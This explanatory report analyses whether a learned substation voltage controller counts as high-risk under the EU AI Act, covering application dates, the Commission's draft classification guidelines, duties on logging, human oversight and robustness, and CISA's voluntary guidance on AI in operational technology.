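The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product they cover, such as a lift or a medical device. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If the substation controller is high-risk, it would come under Annex III.

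The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For the substation, they start on 2 December 2027. The dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if technical standards are late.

A component can count as a safety component because of its intended function or because of what happens when it fails (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes both routes). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the term narrowly for infrastructure. In its summary of the draft, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions that must all hold:

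- The supplier intends the system to be a safety component.
- The system helps to manage and operate one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- The authorities have designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. A safety component must also directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by preventing harm, limiting it, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost don't qualify. The European Commission gives examples of systems that do and don't qualify, and the table follows McCann FitzGerald's account of how the draft classifies them.

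| AI system | High-risk? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data center | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Adjusts traffic lights to suit the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic without changing any signals | No | It only provides information |
| Detects anomalies in critical grid functions, such as stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors functions that the grid depends on |
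| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |

The draft suggests that the substation controller is not high-risk if the supplier sells it to reduce losses, while the conventional regulator and relays handle safety. It probably is high-risk if the supplier sells it to prevent damaging overvoltages and the company is a critical entity.

A controller that does both jobs is harder to classify. The European Commission excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it has no direct link to the harm, even though its errors could affect stability. The substation controller operates equipment, so its link is much more direct. Separate relays may also justify an exemption less well on a grid than in a cooling plant, because disconnections can spread a failure, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

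A cooling optimiser in a data center would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category if the chillers and processors have their own cut-outs. Annex III doesn't list cooling in ordinary offices.

Having a person approve its actions wouldn't exempt the substation controller. According to the European Commission, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. Splitting the controller into a forecaster and a separate program that sends the commands wouldn't exempt it either, because under the draft, the combined system is assessed as a whole. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to have little relevance here because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

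Everything in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) could change in the final version. The opening part of the draft acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Duties for a high-risk controller

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals most directly with learned components. It requires suppliers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to mislead a model. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and requires suppliers to address the risk that a system that keeps learning will be biased by its own earlier outputs. The substation's policy faces this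 risk because it learns from records that its own actions helped to create.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to override it or stop it in a safe state, and must be aware that people tend to rely too much on automation. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. For the substation, a stop control that switches to the conventional regulator could meet much of this duty, if the operators have the training and time to use it.

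Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. To be useful in an investigation, the logs should include the model version as well as the sensor readings and control commands. Six months of logs may be too little to investigate gradual wear or to find when a backdoor entered the training data.

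The Act sets no maximum error rate and does not specify which attacks a controller must withstand. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and a supplier that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Suppliers of infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance, without the independent assessor that functional-safety certification normally involves.

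A high-risk controller that is retrained weekly may not need a new assessment each time. Under the EU AI Act, changes to a learning system don't count as a substantial modification if the supplier planned them in advance and included them in the original assessment. This resembles the change plans used for medical devices.

According to Legal 500, the high-risk rules cover controllers already in service on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A supplier could argue that retraining leaves the design unchanged as long as the sensors, outputs and training method stay the same. If that argument succeeds, a controller installed in November 2027 could run for years without meeting these rules. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

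The duties in Articles 8 to 27 of the EU AI Act don't apply to a controller that isn't high-risk, although attackers could mislead or poison it in the same ways as a high-risk one. A grid company that uses such a controller may still have cybersecurity duties under other EU laws, such as the NIS2 directive, which covers essential services including electricity.

### The CISA guidance and fast controllers

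The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about AI in control systems, but it is voluntary and doesn't change existing legal duties. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", partly because of safety concerns and delays. In its own summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) recommends human involvement in critical decisions, which is easier to reconcile with a controller that makes many routine ones.

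Having an operator approve every action is impractical at the speed of most learned controllers. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, which would take 9.6 hours to check at two minutes each. The substation controller makes 1,440, which would take 48 hours. Operators would either fall behind or approve commands without reading them. With a controller that responds within seconds, like Phaidra's, a person can only set the rules in advance.

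Human approval is not always the safer choice in voltage control, where waiting for a person can also be dangerous, as the slow manual switching in the Iberian blackout showed. Automatic switching doesn't require a learned controller, since a conventional one could do it.

CISA also suggests a more workable arrangement for AI that changes control logic, in which owners can use safety thresholds, independent sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person must step in. At the substation, the policy could make small transformer adjustments alone, but need approval to operate outside its usual range or to load a new model. If nobody answered in time, the system should treat the request as denied and hand control to the conventional regulator.

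Under the guidance, owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which they return to non-AI control, but it gives no figures. Engineers would have to calculate the thresholds from how fast the voltage can change and how long a handover takes. A threshold based only on average performance would miss a rare but dangerous command, so the substation also needs one based on the measured voltage.

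CISA advises pushing data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. This advice suits off-site training better than control from the cloud. The substation can send its records through a one-way link. To avoid a permanent connection, engineers could move the new model file to a test computer in a separate, temporary transfer and check it there before installing it.

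The agencies also recommend contract terms that could fill some of the gaps in the mandatory rules. Suppliers should disclose where their models come from, tell customers if they find signs that the AI could take inappropriate actions, and let the operator disable AI features. The substation's owner could add terms on the origin of training data and advance notice of each retrained model. CISA points to AI security standards from the European standards body ETSI for technical detail, but notes that current AI standards are mostly designed for ordinary IT systems, not for equipment that controls a physical process.
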